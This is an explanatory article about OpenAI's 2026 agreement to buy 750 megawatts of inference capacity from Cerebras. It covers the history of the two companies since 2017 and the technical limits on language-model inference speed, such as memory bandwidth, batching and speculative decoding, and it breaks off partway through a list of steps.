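# OpenAI's 2026 agreement to buy computing capacity from Cerebras

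## What OpenAI and Cerebras announced in January 2026

On January 14, 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced that it would buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras Systems, a chipmaker in Sunnyvale, California. The figure is the electrical power that the machines draw. Cerebras is to install the machines in stages through 2028 and run them in data centers that it builds or leases, and OpenAI will pay to use them. Both companies said the purpose was to make OpenAI's products respond faster.

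Chip manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer, the thin disc on which they build circuits, into many separate processors. Cerebras instead makes the whole wafer into a single processor about the size of a dinner plate. It sells this processor as a faster alternative to the chips of Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI hardware.

### The two companies at the time

At the start of 2026, OpenAI was growing quickly and was short of machines. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026). Four days after the announcement, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published the company's capacity and revenue figures in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). Capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts (200 megawatts) in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025,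 while annualized revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. The Cerebras purchase equals about two-fifths of OpenAI's 2025 capacity.

Friar called compute (computing capacity) the scarcest resource in AI and argued that more of it would have brought in customers and revenue sooner. The figures are consistent with that argument but do not prove it, since a company that gains customers for other reasons will also rent more machines. OpenAI's commitments already far exceeded its revenue. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had some $600 billion in cloud contracts and about $13 billion in revenue for 2025. Friar's revenue figure is higher because it projects the latest pace of sales over a full year.

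Cerebras was a much smaller business. Andrew Feldman, its chief executive, and four colleagues founded it in 2015. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing in May 2026, Cerebras reported revenue of $24.6 million for 2022, $290.3 million for 2024 and $510 million for 2025. Most of its sales had long come from G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, which accounted for 87% of them in the first half of 2024. Cerebras filed to go public that year, then withdrew the filing and raised $1.1 billion from private investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems*. At the time of the OpenAI announcement, Cerebras was discussing a further round of roughly $1 billion at a valuation of $22 billion, according to a person familiar with the talks cited in King and Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *OpenAI signs US$10 bil deal with Cerebras for AI computing*. Sam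 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an early personal investor in Cerebras.

### Training, inference and tokens

The agreement concerns one of the two kinds of work that AI companies do with their computers. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the process of setting them. The developer feeds the model large amounts of data, measures its errors and repeatedly changes the parameters to reduce the errors. Training the largest models takes several months of continuous running across hundreds of thousands of processors, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026).

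Inference is the use of a trained model, whose parameters no longer change, to process new input. ChatGPT runs inference every time someone types a question, and OpenAI wants Cerebras's machines for this work.

A model handles text in tokens, units about the length of a short word or part of one. It takes the user's request as a sequence of tokens, calculates which token should come next, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. In the basic procedure, a reply of a thousand tokens takes a thousand such steps. Developers who build on a company's models usually pay per token, with request and reply tokens counted separately. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) treats the token as a commodity on which traders could one day write futures contracts.

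The same paper explains why inference has become central to the industry's spending. A developer pays to train a model once but pays for inference with every request, so inference can end up costing more than training for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The paper cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that inference made up over 60% of the computation at major AI providers in early 2025. The reference it gives is dated 2023, so the figure deserves some caution. But *Photons = Tokens* (2026), which compares electricity and tokens in the United States, puts training at 30 to 40% of AI electricity, leaving 60 to 70% for inference.

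A change in the models has also added to the computing load. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers have improved their systems by letting them use more computing power to generate intermediate steps before the final reply. The largest gains came on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Users wait longer for the reply because the intermediate steps also consist of tokens that the model must generate. Cerebras bases much of its sales case on this point. It argues that demand for inference grows with the number of users, how often they use AI and the computation each use requires, and that all three are rising together.

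Most training and inference runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed these chips to draw images on a screen, which requires many small calculations at the same time. Language models need the same kind of arithmetic, and GPUs do it far better than the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that AI companies use. When Cerebras advertises its machines as fast, it is comparing them with GPUs.

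### Why the industry counts computing in megawatts

A megawatt is a million watts, and a watt measures how quickly a device uses energy. King and Ghaffary compare a gigawatt to the capacity of a conventional nuclear power plant, so the Cerebras machines would need about three-quarters of one plant's output when all are running.

AI companies buy computing by the megawatt partly because they use several kinds of chip. A count that mixed Nvidia's GPUs with Cerebras's wafers would mean very little, but their power can be added up. Chips also change every year or two, while a building's electricity supply stays much the same and limits how many machines the building can hold. Finance chiefs and suppliers can therefore plan in megawatts years before anyone knows which model of chip will be installed.

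Power translates into output once the energy cost of a token is known:

tokens per second = power in watts ÷ energy per token in joules

*Photons = Tokens* assumes 0.0005 watt-hours, or 1.8 joules, per token. At that rate, 750 megawatts would yield about 417 million tokens per second, or 1.5 trillion an hour. This is only an illustration, because the assumed rate describes AI hardware in general. If Cerebras's machines needed twice the energy per token, the output would fall by half. Machines that drew 750 megawatts continuously would use about 6.6 terawatt-hours in a year, roughly a tenth of the 65 terawatt-hours that *Photons = Tokens* gives for all AI in the United States in 2024.

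Megawatts indicate how much total work a group of machines can do, but not how long each user waits for an answer. Two data centers of equal power could produce the same number of tokens per hour, one by serving a few people very quickly and the other by serving many people slowly. OpenAI said its purpose was to shorten the wait, which the deal's headline number does not measure.

### The statements of January 14

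OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was adding 750 megawatts of "ultra low-latency" compute, latency being the time a user waits for a response. It described using an AI product as a loop in which a person sends a request, the model works on it and something comes back. OpenAI argued that when the answer arrives in real time, people do more with the product, stay longer and give it more valuable work, but it offered no measurements to support this. The capacity would arrive in several stages through 2028, and the company planned to bring the new machines into its inference systems in phases and extend them to more kinds of work over time.

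Sachin Katti of OpenAI described the purchase as part of a portfolio that matches "the right systems to the right workloads". This suggests that OpenAI would use Cerebras's machines for the jobs where speed matters most and keep its other suppliers for the rest. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further, promising that the partnership would make ChatGPT the fastest AI platform in the world.

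Cerebras (2026) published its own announcement the same day, with the same figure of 750 megawatts. It said that installation would begin in 2026 and called the project the largest high-speed inference deployment in the world. Cerebras did not define "high-speed", so this claim is hard to check. The company also wrote that language models respond up to 15 times faster on its hardware than on GPU-based systems. According to a note at the foot of the page, the comparisons rest on outside benchmarks or Cerebras's internal tests, and results may vary with the task, configuration, date and model. King and Ghaffary reported that the companies gave the factor of 15 for one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download. The companies gave no comparable figure for the larger models behind ChatGPT.

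Cerebras would host the machines, according to the joint statement quoted by King and Ghaffary. Kachwala and Hu of Reuters report in *OpenAI signs $10 billion computing deal with Nvidia challenger Cerebras* that Cerebras would build or lease data centers and fill them with its chips, and OpenAI would pay to use the machines remotely as a cloud service. OpenAI was therefore buying the use of computers, although many headlines described a chip deal. Cerebras, which had half a billion dollars in annual revenue, had to find the buildings and electricity. Feldman told CNBC that Cerebras had more than enough capacity for OpenAI's needs.

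Both companies wrote "750 megawatts" in their posts, without a qualifier. In the first Reuters report, *OpenAI to buy compute capacity from Cerebras in latest AI deal*, Kachwala (2026) wrote that OpenAI had agreed to purchase "up to" that amount, and other outlets used the same phrase. "Up to" sets a ceiling, while the unqualified figure suggests a fixed quantity. The unqualified figure is better supported, because Cerebras wrote in its prospectus four months later that OpenAI had agreed to deploy 750 megawatts.

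Neither post contained a schedule with the size of each stage, a list of sites, or the names of the OpenAI models that would run on the new machines.

### The price

The companies did not say what OpenAI would pay. The figure reported worldwide that day, more than $10 billion, came from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported it first. Reuters initially repeated the figure, crediting the Journal, and Kachwala and Hu then confirmed it through their own source. Bloomberg also attributed it to people familiar with the matter. Three newsrooms reporting the same figure is stronger evidence than a single report, but because every source was anonymous, readers could not tell whether the reporters had spoken to different people.

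"More than $10 billion" sets a minimum, but headlines often shortened it to a "$10 billion deal", as in insideHPC's *Cerebras Scores $10B Deal with OpenAI* (2026). Spread evenly over three years, the minimum would bring Cerebras about $3.3 billion a year, more than six times its revenue for 2025.

The press also described OpenAI's motive somewhat differently from the announcements. The Journal, as quoted by insideHPC, described OpenAI as "racing to secure access to more data-center capacity", while OpenAI wrote almost entirely about speed. The two motives are compatible, and Friar's remarks on scarcity four days later suggest that OpenAI had both. They would justify different prices, however, because a buyer who needs tokens sooner may pay more for each one than a buyer who only needs more of them.

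In its May 2026 prospectus, Cerebras valued the deal at more than $20 billion. According to MicroVentures' *Dissecting Cerebras S-1*, the company's filings also disclosed a $1 billion loan from OpenAI and a warrant that gives OpenAI the right to buy about 33.4 million Cerebras shares at a fixed price.

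## How the partnership came about, 2017 to 2026

In its January announcement, Cerebras called the partnership "a decade in the making" and wrote that its teams and OpenAI's had met frequently since 2017. Court documents show that OpenAI was thinking that year of acquiring Cerebras or merging with it, mainly to get better hardware for training. The two did not sign a supply contract until December 2025.

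OpenAI and Cerebras are both roughly a decade old. OpenAI announced its existence in December 2015, as a nonprofit research laboratory. Feldman and his colleagues founded Cerebras the same year and incorporated it in April 2016, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing (Cerebras, 2026). The earliest contact Cerebras mentions was in 2017, so the relationship was at most nine years old when the companies announced the agreement.

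### OpenAI's plan to acquire Cerebras

Most of the evidence about 2017 comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, sued the company over its change from a nonprofit into a profit-seeking business. OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing old emails and text messages under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI chose the messages to support its defense, so they give a one-sided picture of the quarrel. The remarks about Cerebras are incidental to that quarrel, so there is less reason to doubt them.

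In the summer of 2017, OpenAI had 55 employees and about 600 GPUs. Its researchers were training a program to play the video game Dota 2 and had found they needed far more computing power than expected. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, wrote to Musk in June that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. Musk replied that they should find the least expensive way to ensure computing power was not a constraint.

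Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer plan on July 12. He argued that breakthroughs in AI had usually come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers find it hard to keep track of longer experiments. On this view, hardware speed limits how large a model researchers can usefully work on. He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, and then an "overwhelming hardware advantage" over other laboratories.

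He considered two ways to get it. One was a card with four chips, which an engineer whose name OpenAI redacted had offered to build within two years. Sutskever thought the card would bring OpenAI almost level with Google. The other was exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, whose design he rated far above that card and above the Google chip he compared it with. He wrote that having them to itself would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors "if they're real". That was a serious doubt, because Cerebras did not have a working product until 2019.

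The next day, Brockman described a meeting with Musk to Shivon Zilis, who acted as a liaison between Musk and OpenAI. He and Musk had talked "a bit" about a "reverse merger" involving Cerebras. In a reverse merger, one company formally takes over another, but the owners of the second company control the combined business. Brockman did not write which company would have taken over the other. The two men then discussed whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit. A week later, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should become a for-profit company from 2018 and work on both AI research and hardware.

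Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI considered teaming up with Tesla to buy big chip company Cerebras* quotes another email from Sutskever, with an agenda that included negotiating merger terms with Cerebras and doing more due diligence. By September, the founders were discussing a purchase through Tesla, Musk's carmaker. Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email of September 20, arguing that Tesla's duty to earn as much as it can for its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission. They also wrote "in the event we decide to buy Cerebras", so the founders had not yet settled on a purchase.

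OpenAI could hardly have paid for the acquisition without money from Musk or another source. Sutskever had estimated the equipment cost of his 5,000 GPUs at no more than $12 million, while investors valued Cerebras at over $1 billion by November 2018. In the same September email, Sutskever and Brockman challenged Musk's demand for control of the planned for-profit company. Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over, and he left OpenAI's board the following February. By December 2018, Altman was arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, whose cloud service supplied OpenAI through its years of fastest growth.

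Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in 2026. According to Glitchwire's *What OpenAI Saw in Cerebras*, Brockman testified that Cerebras's planned chips were "the compute we thought we were going to need" and that Musk had been open to a deal. The article also quotes a 2017 email from Brockman saying that exclusive access to the hardware would give OpenAI an overwhelming advantage over Google. Glitchwire is a little-known site, but its account closely matches Sutskever's email of July 12. The article attributes the failure of the merger to the dispute over control, which fits the dates. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI in May, after the defense argued that Musk had known about the for-profit plans and had sued too late. The verdict does not resolve any questions about Cerebras because the case concerned OpenAI's structure.

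OpenAI's founders wrote all of the 2017 messages quoted here. The messages show that OpenAI studied Cerebras's design and considered buying the company, but not whether Cerebras wanted to sell or how far it negotiated. They also do not confirm that the teams kept meeting "frequently" after 2017. OpenAI did not become a customer at that stage.

### Altman's investment

Altman also invested his own money in Cerebras in 2017, according to *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO* (Fahrutdinov, 2026). Documents from the Musk case listed his holding as 89,373 shares, worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025. That value is consistent with the price of just over $36 a share that investors had paid in Cerebras's most recent funding round.

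Brockman invested in the same year, Glitchwire reports, and held about 78,000 shares at the end of 2025. Neither article gives the month the two men bought their shares, so it is unclear whether they invested before, during or after the merger discussions. The order matters to Musk's complaint. According to AIChief's *OpenAI's cozy partner Cerebras is on track for a blockbuster IPO*, his lawyers claim he did not know about the investments. Under cross-examination, Brockman acknowledged that the investment and the merger talks had overlapped but said it "wasn't something on my mind".

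The shareholdings gave two of OpenAI's leaders a personal reason to follow Cerebras's progress, and Altman's stake later left him open to accusations of a conflict of interest. The shareholdings did not create any business between the two companies.

### Cerebras's years of few customers

After the merger idea lapsed, Cerebras still had to make its chip work. The hardest part was packaging, which means attaching the silicon to a circuit board, powering it and removing the heat. The engineers also had to keep such a large chip from cracking. Cerebras was spending about $8 million a month before it solved the problem in July 2019. A merger in 2017 would have given OpenAI an unfinished design and two more years of expensive engineering.

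Cerebras recorded its first revenue in 2019. In a letter in the prospectus, the founders write that they delivered their first systems in 2020 and a second generation in 2022, but that "the market wasn't ready" because training AI models was still specialist work and GPUs were not yet limiting it. The early buyers were mostly drug companies such as GlaxoSmithKline and AstraZeneca, and public research centers such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They used the machines for scientific computing as well as for AI.

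Cerebras's founders write that change arrived with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, but Cerebras's finances suggest that it came more slowly. Revenue rose to $78.7 million in 2023, but in 2024 the company sold shares for less than $15 each, about half the price of its 2021 round, according to *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*. By then, AI companies had been competing for Nvidia's GPUs for more than a year, yet very little of the enormous demand for AI hardware had reached Cerebras.

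Most of Cerebras's growth came from G42, an Abu Dhabi company that agreed in July 2023 to pay around $100 million for the first of up to nine supercomputers. Cerebras had not had a commercial relationship on this scale before, and it became dependent on one foreign buyer.

### The security review and the first attempt to go public

In September 2024, Cerebras filed to sell shares to the public. G42 had also agreed to become a large shareholder. It planned to buy $335 million worth of shares by April 15, 2025, according to NBC Miami. Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) gives the number of shares as more than 22 million. That implies a price of about $15 a share, close to what other investors paid in 2024.

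The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can review foreign purchases of this kind for risks to national security. The concern in this case was China, because G42 once had close ties with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and chips. G42 had to cut ties with Huawei and sign a security agreement with the US government to get a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft cleared in 2024, as CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025) recounts.

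Cerebras and G42 had voluntarily notified the committee of the share purchase. They later changed the terms to give G42 non-voting shares, and argued that the purchase no longer needed a review. They asked to withdraw the notice in September 2024, but the committee was still dealing with the matter in March 2025, according to AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025). Three people familiar with the thinking of Cerebras's executives told reporters that the executives remained confident of approval and planned to go ahead with the listing once they had it.

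On March 31, 2025, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, but it still did not go public. In September it raised $1.1 billion from private investors in a round led by the investment firms Fidelity and Atreides Management, and in October it withdrew the 2024 filing. The security review explains the delay up to March, but it had been over for six months when Cerebras gave up the listing. The private money is a more likely reason for the withdrawal, since it removed the immediate need to sell shares to the public.

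The episode is relevant to the OpenAI agreement because it showed the drawbacks of relying on G42. Investors had worried about how much of Cerebras's revenue came from Abu Dhabi, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026), and the contracts with OpenAI and Amazon's cloud division appeared to address that worry when Cerebras filed again in April 2026. Having a large American customer was therefore valuable to Cerebras beyond the revenue it brought in.

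### From an inference service to a contract

In August 2024, Cerebras launched an inference service, which runs language models on its own machines and lets customers send requests over the internet. Until then, its revenue had come mostly from selling complete systems. The service required Cerebras to invest in data centers and gave it a product suited to AI companies with many users. In early 2025, the French AI developer Mistral and the search company Perplexity began using Cerebras's hardware for their own products. In April, Meta began using it for a service that gives programmers access to its Llama models. These deals showed that other AI companies would pay for faster answers.

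In August 2025, Cerebras began offering its customers an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had just released it along with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters. Before the release, OpenAI worked with several hardware companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, so that the models would run well on their machines.

This technical cooperation went beyond the contacts of 2017, but it did not make OpenAI a buyer. Any company could host the models without a supply contract, and Cerebras's customers paid Cerebras to use them. The release let OpenAI see how one of its models performed on the wafer-sized chip, and the companies later based their claim of a 15-fold gain in speed on the same model.

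Any business between OpenAI and Cerebras before December 2025 must have been small compared with the contract that followed, which was worth more than $20 billion. G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi accounted for 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, which leaves about $71 million for all other customers.

Cerebras dates that contract, the Master Relationship Agreement, to December 2025. Newcomer's *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving* also places the partnership in late 2025. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion in December, so the deal was already in effect when the companies announced it on January 14. The agreement is the first step in this history that clearly made OpenAI a major customer.

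When OpenAI was considering a merger in 2017, Sutskever wanted exclusive access to Cerebras's chips. The 2026 agreement restricts Cerebras from selling certain products and services to named competitors of OpenAI. The two companies also agreed to design future models and Cerebras hardware together. OpenAI thus obtained some of the advantages its founders had hoped to get from a merger, though Cerebras remained independent and could still sell to many other customers.

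### What changed in 2025

The January announcements do not describe the negotiations, so the reasons for the timing have to be inferred from what each company needed. Cerebras's founders attribute the change to demand for speed. They write that by early 2025 AI had become good enough for people to use everywhere, and that by the end of the year fast inference was running the most valuable kinds of work. Their main example is the coding agent, a program that writes software, tests it and corrects its own mistakes. An agent may take many such steps before it finishes, and a delay at each one adds to the programmer's wait.

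The founders were selling shares when they wrote this, so they had good reason to present speed as the decisive factor. OpenAI also needed more computing capacity, wanted to depend less on Nvidia, and possibly wanted to reduce its computing costs, according to Gardizy and Pau in *OpenAI to Spend More Than $20 Billion on Cerebras Chips*.

Speed explains OpenAI's choice of Cerebras better than a shortage of machines or a wish for more suppliers. Cerebras was a small company with a short record of running data centers, but it offered speed that larger suppliers did not. The other two reasons would explain only why OpenAI was signing contracts with several chip companies at the time.

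Cerebras was also in a better position to accept such a contract than it had been a year earlier. At the end of 2024, its inference service was a few months old and the security review was delaying its plan to go public. By December 2025, the review was over, several AI companies were using the service, and Cerebras had $1.1 billion in new capital. OpenAI's loan added nearly as much, which suggests that Cerebras still could not easily have paid for the first machines and data centers alone.

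## Why language models answer slowly: latency, throughput and memory bandwidth

OpenAI wrote in January that it was buying "ultra low-latency" compute, but it did not say how fast that was. Engineers divide latency, the user's wait for a response, into two parts. The time to first token runs from the moment a request arrives until the reply begins. The time per output token is the gap between each token and the next. Together they determine when the reply is complete:

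time to complete reply = time to first token + (number of tokens − 1) × time per output token

Low-latency inference means running a model so that each user gets a complete reply quickly. Both the wait before the reply begins and the time to generate the rest must be short. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) lists typical targets. Chat services aim to begin a reply within 0.5 to 2 seconds, and coding and voice services within 0.2 seconds. Each later token should take 50 to 100 milliseconds, a rate of 10 to 20 tokens per second.

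The time per token matters more in long replies. Suppose the first token of a 1,000-token reply arrives after one second and the rest follow at intervals of 50 milliseconds. The whole reply takes about 51 seconds. Halving the time to first token would save half a second, while reducing the interval to 5 milliseconds would cut the total to about 6 seconds.

Reasoning models make the difference larger because they generate intermediate steps before the first token the user can see, as Ma and Patterson point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). At 50 milliseconds each, 2,000 hidden tokens would delay the visible answer by 100 seconds.

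The industry has no agreed threshold for "low latency", but MLPerf, a widely used set of speed tests, comes closest to setting one. Its standard server test for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, requires a first token within 2 seconds and at least 12.5 tokens per second for each user, according to Nvidia. MLCommons (2026), the group that runs MLPerf, has since added an interactive test for the same model. According to Nvidia, the interactive test's minimum token rate is five times faster, which works out at about 62 tokens per second, and its time to first token is 1.3 times shorter.

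Throughput is the number of tokens a system produces per second across all its users. A server that gives 100 people 10 tokens per second each has ten times the throughput of one that gives a single person 100 tokens per second, but its users wait about ten times as long for a reply of the same length. The way a model generates text makes it hard to combine the low cost per token that comes from high throughput with the fast replies that come from low latency.

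### What happens to a request

A language model is a stack of layers, and every token passes through all of them. Most of the model's parameters are weights, the numbers the processor multiplies each layer's input by.

When a request arrives, the system first runs prefill, the stage in which the model processes the whole prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are already known, so the processor can handle them at the same time. It fetches a weight from memory once and applies it to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The processor's arithmetic speed therefore usually limits how fast prefill runs. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of its reply.

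Prefill also creates the KV cache. At each layer, the model calculates two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values. It compares later tokens with the keys to work out which earlier tokens are relevant, and then uses the values to draw information from them. The system stores both sets so that it does not have to calculate them again. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, works out the size of the cache for Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters:

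2 (keys and values) × 80 layers × 8 sets per layer × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

A conversation of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long book, therefore needs a cache of 42 gigabytes (GB).

The system then moves to decode, where the model generates the rest of the reply one token at a time, so it cannot process the tokens together as it did in prefill. For each new token, the processor runs through all the layers again and reads the entire KV cache, which grows by one entry each time.

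The processor also has to read the weights again, because they do not fit on the chip. A GPU keeps them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, and has only a little memory on the chip. Nvidia's H100 has about 50 MB of on-chip cache, according to *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), while a single layer of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.75 GB. The processor loads part of a layer, uses it and overwrites it with the next part, so the first layer is no longer on the chip by the time the processor has finished the last.

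Decode needs very little arithmetic for each byte it reads. For one user, the processor performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and each weight takes up two bytes at 16-bit precision, so it performs about one operation per byte. Singh calculates that an H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle during decode for a single user. The user would get tokens sooner only if the chip could read its memory faster or had less to read, so faster arithmetic would not help.

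Operators often run prefill and decode on separate servers because the two place different demands on a machine. In December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a joint system that uses Nvidia's GPUs for prefill and Cerebras's machines for decode.

### The memory-bandwidth limit

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move between its memory and its processing units each second. It sets an upper limit on the speed of decode:

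tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, apply this bound to a dense model with 70 billion parameters. A dense model uses all of its weights for every token. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the processor must read 140 GB each time. Nvidia's B200, a package of two chips that work as one GPU, has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes (8,000 GB) per second:

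8,000 ÷ 140 ≈ 57 tokens per second

An operator can divide the weights among several GPUs, which read their shares at the same time. Eight B200 packages have a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second, which raises the limit to about 457 tokens per second.

Developers can also shrink the weights. Storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the data read per token to 35 GB and raises the limit for one B200 to 229 tokens per second. This loses some accuracy, although Patel and Singh cite methods that keep the loss small. Long conversations lower the limit. With 128,000 tokens in the KV cache, the processor reads 182 GB per token at 16 bits, and Singh puts the limit for one B200 at 44 tokens per second.

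Cerebras advertises 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of a B200 package. Bandwidth sets only an upper limit on speed, and other delays keep real systems below it, so the advertised ratio does not mean that replies arrive 2,625 times sooner.

One such delay arises because a GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs, each of which the host computer has to launch. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured decode for a single user on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Nvidia's L4, a slow and inexpensive GPU, reached 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the much faster H100 reached only 27%. The study attributes the gap to launch overhead. The H100 finishes each program so quickly that it spends much of its time waiting for the next one. The problem is probably smaller for a 70-billion-parameter model, because each program has more data to read.

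Dividing a model among GPUs adds another delay, since they must stop and combine their results several times in every layer. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B can decode at most 234 tokens per second on H100s, using 26 of them. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, those 26 GPUs could reach about 620 tokens per second. Using more than 26 would make the reply slower, because the extra communication would take longer than the time saved reading from memory.

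Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, are more optimistic about large groups of chips. In their calculations for the same model, going from 8 chips to 128 provides sixteen times the bandwidth but only about four times the speed for one user, from 486 to about 2,100 tokens per second. Davies and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, assume that chips can combine results in 0.2 to 1.5 microseconds. Erdil's full model uses at least 6.8 microseconds, a figure taken from Nvidia's communication software. The more optimistic result therefore depends on faster connections than GPU systems had at the time.

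Erdil also compares Nvidia with Groq, another maker of inference chips. Each Groq processor had 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth, about 24 times as much as an Nvidia H100, but the fastest service on Groq's chips was generally only two to three times as fast as the fastest on Nvidia's.

### Models that use only some of their weights

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. The bound then depends on the weights used for that token, called the active weights, rather than on the model's full size.

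The claim that Cerebras is up to 15 times faster than GPUs is based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. According to MLCommons, this model has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token. If each parameter is stored in 16 bits, the processor reads about 10 GB per token, so a GPU with 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth could generate at most about 780 tokens per second. The limit would be about 34 for a dense model of the same total size, which uses all its parameters for every token. Storing the parameters in fewer bits would raise both limits.

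All 117 billion parameters must still be in memory, because the next token may need different experts. At 16 bits they take up 234 GB, which is more than the 192 GB of a B200 but less than the 288 GB of its successor, the B300. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists the same bandwidth for both chips. Mixture-of-experts models thus reduce how much a chip has to read without reducing how much it has to store. Ma and Patterson add that these models increase communication, since large ones need more chips.

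When a model reads less data per token, the other delays account for more of the waiting time. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) gives the example of GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters. At 8 bits it reads 42 GB per token, so eight B200s could in theory generate about 1,500 tokens per second for one user. Software written to remove launch delays reached 494 tokens per second, and the best result with conventional software at the same precision was 136.

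### Batching and the cost of speed

A GPU that serves one user leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle, so operators process requests from many users in a batch. The processor reads each weight once and applies it to the next token of every user. With sixteen users, reading 140 GB of weights can produce sixteen tokens instead of one.

The users cannot share their KV caches, however, because each has a different conversation. The time for one step of decode depends on the weights plus all the caches:

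time per step ≥ (bytes of weights + number of users × bytes of cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

The table applies this formula to Llama 3 70B on one B200. It assumes 16-bit weights and an 8,000-token conversation for each user, which requires 2.6 GB of cache.

| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 GB | 56 | 56 |
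| 4 | 150 GB | 53 | 213 |
| 16 | 182 GB | 44 | 704 |

With sixteen users instead of one, each person's replies arrive about a fifth more slowly, but the GPU produces more than twelve times as many tokens. The hourly rental cost is the same, so the cost per token falls by about 92%. An operator who reserves the GPU for one person has to charge that person for the whole machine.

Larger batches eventually stop helping. A B200 has 192 GB of memory, which leaves room for only a few more conversations of this length. Even with more memory, the caches would soon account for most of the data read. Singh calculates that in a batch of 32, the caches are larger than the model's weights once each conversation exceeds about 13,400 tokens. Beyond that length, adding users slows everyone down and saves little. With short conversations, arithmetic becomes the limit instead, at roughly 295 users on an H100.

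Mixture-of-experts models lose part of their speed advantage in a batch, because different users need different experts. If a model uses one expert in every *s* for each token, and users' tokens select experts independently, Erdil gives the share that the processor must read for *b* users as:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b*

If a model uses one expert in 32 for each token, the processor reads about 3% of the experts at each step for a single user, 22% for 8 users and 64% for 32. At 128 users, it reads almost all of them. Batching still lowers the cost per token, but it slows each user's responses more than it would with a dense model.

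These effects force operators to trade speed for each user against cost per token. In one configuration described by SemiAnalysis, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output of each GPU from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Replies that arrived ten times faster therefore took about thirty times as much GPU time per token. The trade-off is steeper than in the table because higher speeds require small batches spread over several GPUs, which spend more of their time waiting for each other.

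The cost per token also rises unevenly with speed. For a newer GLM model on B300s, SemiAnalysis lists a cost of $0.09 per million tokens when each user receives 205 tokens per second and $0.15 at 262, an increase of two-thirds for a 28% gain in speed. Near the maximum speed, the difference can be far greater. Davies and colleagues calculate that, for Llama 3 70B with short conversations, reducing each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second lets the system produce nearly thirty times as many tokens for the same power.

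If OpenAI uses its 750 megawatts to give each user very fast replies, it may get far fewer tokens in total than the same power would produce in GPUs running large batches. The difference depends on whether Cerebras's hardware loses less throughput than GPUs do when generating replies at high speed.

### Speculative decoding

Software can also speed up decode by producing several tokens for each reading of the weights. The most common method is speculative decoding, which pairs the large model with a small, fast one. Erdil describes the procedure:

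1. The small model proposes the next few tokens, for example four.
2. The large model processes all four together, as it would in prefill, and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each one.
3. The system goes through the proposals in order. It accepts each one with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability that the large model gave the token and *q* the probability that the small model gave it.
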